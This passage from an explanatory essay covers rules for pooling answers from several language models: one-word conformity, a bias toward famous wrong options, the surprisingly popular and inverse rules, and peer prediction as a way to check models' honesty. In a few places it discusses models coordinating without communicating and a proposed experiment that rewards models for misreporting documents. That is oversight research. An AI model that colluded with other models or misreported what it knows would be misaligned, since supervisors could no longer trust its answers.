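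Models also converge on questions that have many correct answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples in 96 categories, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. The heavily trained assistants from the major laboratories gave the most similar answers, and supervisors may find these models' answers the hardest to check.

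Any familiar tree is a correct answer, so the census measures shared habits rather than shared errors. But those habits could help models coordinate without communicating. Subtracting the expert's first forecast is meant to keep such coordination from raising scores. An expert that already gave "oak" a 95 percent probability would award at most 0.05 points for a match. An expert that didn't account for the habit might raise its forecast from 30 percent to 95 percent after receiving the source's answer, and award 1.15 points for an uninformative match. Weak experts may be better at exposing deception, but they may also predict other models' default answers less accurately.

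### Famous wrong answers

One possible cause of shared mistakes is that models prefer well-known names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) changed only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each option was. When every wrong option was better known than the correct one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 58.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8 to 55.4.

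The effect was not consistent. Some smaller models did about as well or slightly better with the famous options, perhaps because a famous but irrelevant name is easy to rule out. The falls in accuracy are better evidence than the strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong, which Abdallah and colleagues also emphasise. Every wrong option in that test was more popular than the correct one, so the correlation was almost inevitable.

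On the Philadelphia question, the majority also chose a famous wrong answer, and the surprisingly popular rule corrected it. One might hope the rule would do the same for language models.

### Why the surprisingly popular rule can lose to a majority

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the rule to groups of language models and found that it often did worse than a majority vote. They calculated the predictions from how often each pair of models had given the same answers across a whole dataset, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers. They assumed that the organiser shuffles the options, so that the correct answer is equally likely to be A or B.

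This removes the information that makes the rule work. People predicted many yes votes on Philadelphia because of something they knew about that question. A prediction based on thousands of other questions, with the options shuffled, contains no such knowledge. If all the models are equally accurate and there are two options, an answer needs more than half the votes to be surprisingly popular, so the rule always agrees with the majority.

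If some models are more accurate than others, the rule can do worse. In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two choose between A and B by coin toss. Suppose A is correct and both of the random models say B, which happens a quarter of the time. The rule predicts each model's vote from the answers of the other three.

1. The second reliable model said A, which makes it certain that the first would too. The coin-tossers' answers say nothing about the first model, so each implies a 50 percent chance. The average is 67 percent.
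2. The same calculation for the second reliable model also gives 67 percent.
3. No answer helps to predict a coin-tosser, so each has a 50 percent chance of voting for A.
4. The predicted vote for A is therefore 2.33. It got only 2 votes, so the rule picks B.

The reliable models' agreement counts against them because it was predictable. Here, a predictable vote suggests that two models are good at the task, whereas in the human examples it suggested that common knowledge might be misleading people.

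Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the adjustment. Their inverse rule computes what the prediction would have been if each of the other models had given the opposite answer. (With more than two options, it averages over the answers the model did not give.) If the second reliable model had answered B, the first could not have answered A, so the average for the first falls to 33 percent. The same goes for the second, and the total predicted vote for A is now 1.67. A got more votes than that, so the inverse rule picks it. Over all the possible coin tosses, the inverse rule is right every time, a majority vote 87.5 percent of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule 75 percent of the time.

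They prove that this ordering holds generally for the correct answer's average lead over its benchmark, as long as the models do no worse than guessing and their errors are independent. The proof extends to questions whose varying difficulty makes all the models do better or worse together. However, a larger average lead does not always produce more correct answers.

### The inverse rule on real questions

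Ai and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets. In UltraFeedback the task is to pick the better of two responses, MMLU contains exam questions with four options, and in ARMMAN the task is to predict whether a mother in India will listen to an automated health message. They formed each group by taking either the stronger or the weaker model from each of four families, which gave 16 possible groups. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers for the group of stronger models.

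| Dataset | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Inverse rule | Best single model | Groups in which the surprisingly popular rule beat the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 72.25 | 73.26 | 73.14 | 15 of 16 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 88.26 | 90.01 | 91.02 | 0 of 16 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 84.60 | 85.78 | 85.32 | 4 of 16 |

The surprisingly popular rule lost to the majority in 29 of the 48 comparisons, but it won nearly all of those on UltraFeedback, contrary to what the theory would suggest. The inverse rule beat the majority in 46 of the 48. Its gains for the strongest models were about one percentage point or less. On MMLU, an organiser who knew which single model was best would have done better to use that model.

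Shared mistakes remained a problem. On 13,886 MMLU questions, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17.2 percent of these and the inverse rule on 18.7 percent. The best of the paper's methods reached 24.8 percent, about the same as random guessing.

That method weights each model by its estimated accuracy, which it infers from how often the models agree. This works if the models' errors are independent, but it can fail if some models are copies of each other. Suppose there are two identical models that are right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and one independent model that is right 90 percent of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third model 58 percent of the time. The agreement rates would be the same if the copies were always right and the third model was right only 58 percent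 of the time. The method would therefore favor the copies, although the third model is right in six out of seven cases where it disagrees with them.

Ai and colleagues included groups made up of a stronger and a weaker model from each of two families, and their methods still beat a majority vote. This suggests the methods can work when models are moderately related. But a stronger and a weaker model from the same family differ much more than two copies of one model do, and an organiser can't always tell how closely two companies' models are related.

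Their results also leave open how well the original rule would work if the models themselves predicted the votes on each question. A model that correctly answers that Harrisburg is the capital might also correctly predict that weaker models tend to answer Philadelphia. An organiser could test this by asking models for their predictions, though these would need to be accurate enough to show when a mistake is common.

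### Tests without an answer key

The tests of peer prediction and the inverse rule all used questions with recorded answers. Qiu and colleagues hid the answers from their method and used them only to measure accuracy, and Ai and colleagues used only labeled datasets. For UltraFeedback, the recorded answer is only a preference between two responses. Parikh did ask questions with no single correct answer, but to measure conformity rather than to test a way to score models.

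Hiding the answer key is a reasonable way to check that a method can run without one. It doesn't show that the method works on questions nobody can answer. The models may have learned the answers to exam questions, or how to work them out, from their training text. They would then agree on the truth for a reason that doesn't apply to an open question about alignment.

Researchers could still test honesty on open questions by controlling what each model knows. They could give several models different documents about an unresolved dispute, reward some of them for misreporting what the documents support, and see whether peer prediction gets those models to report accurately again. Weaver and Prelec did something similar with people by asking them about films that did not exist. Researchers would not need to know the answer to the dispute, and they could include groups where most models had read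 the same misleading document.
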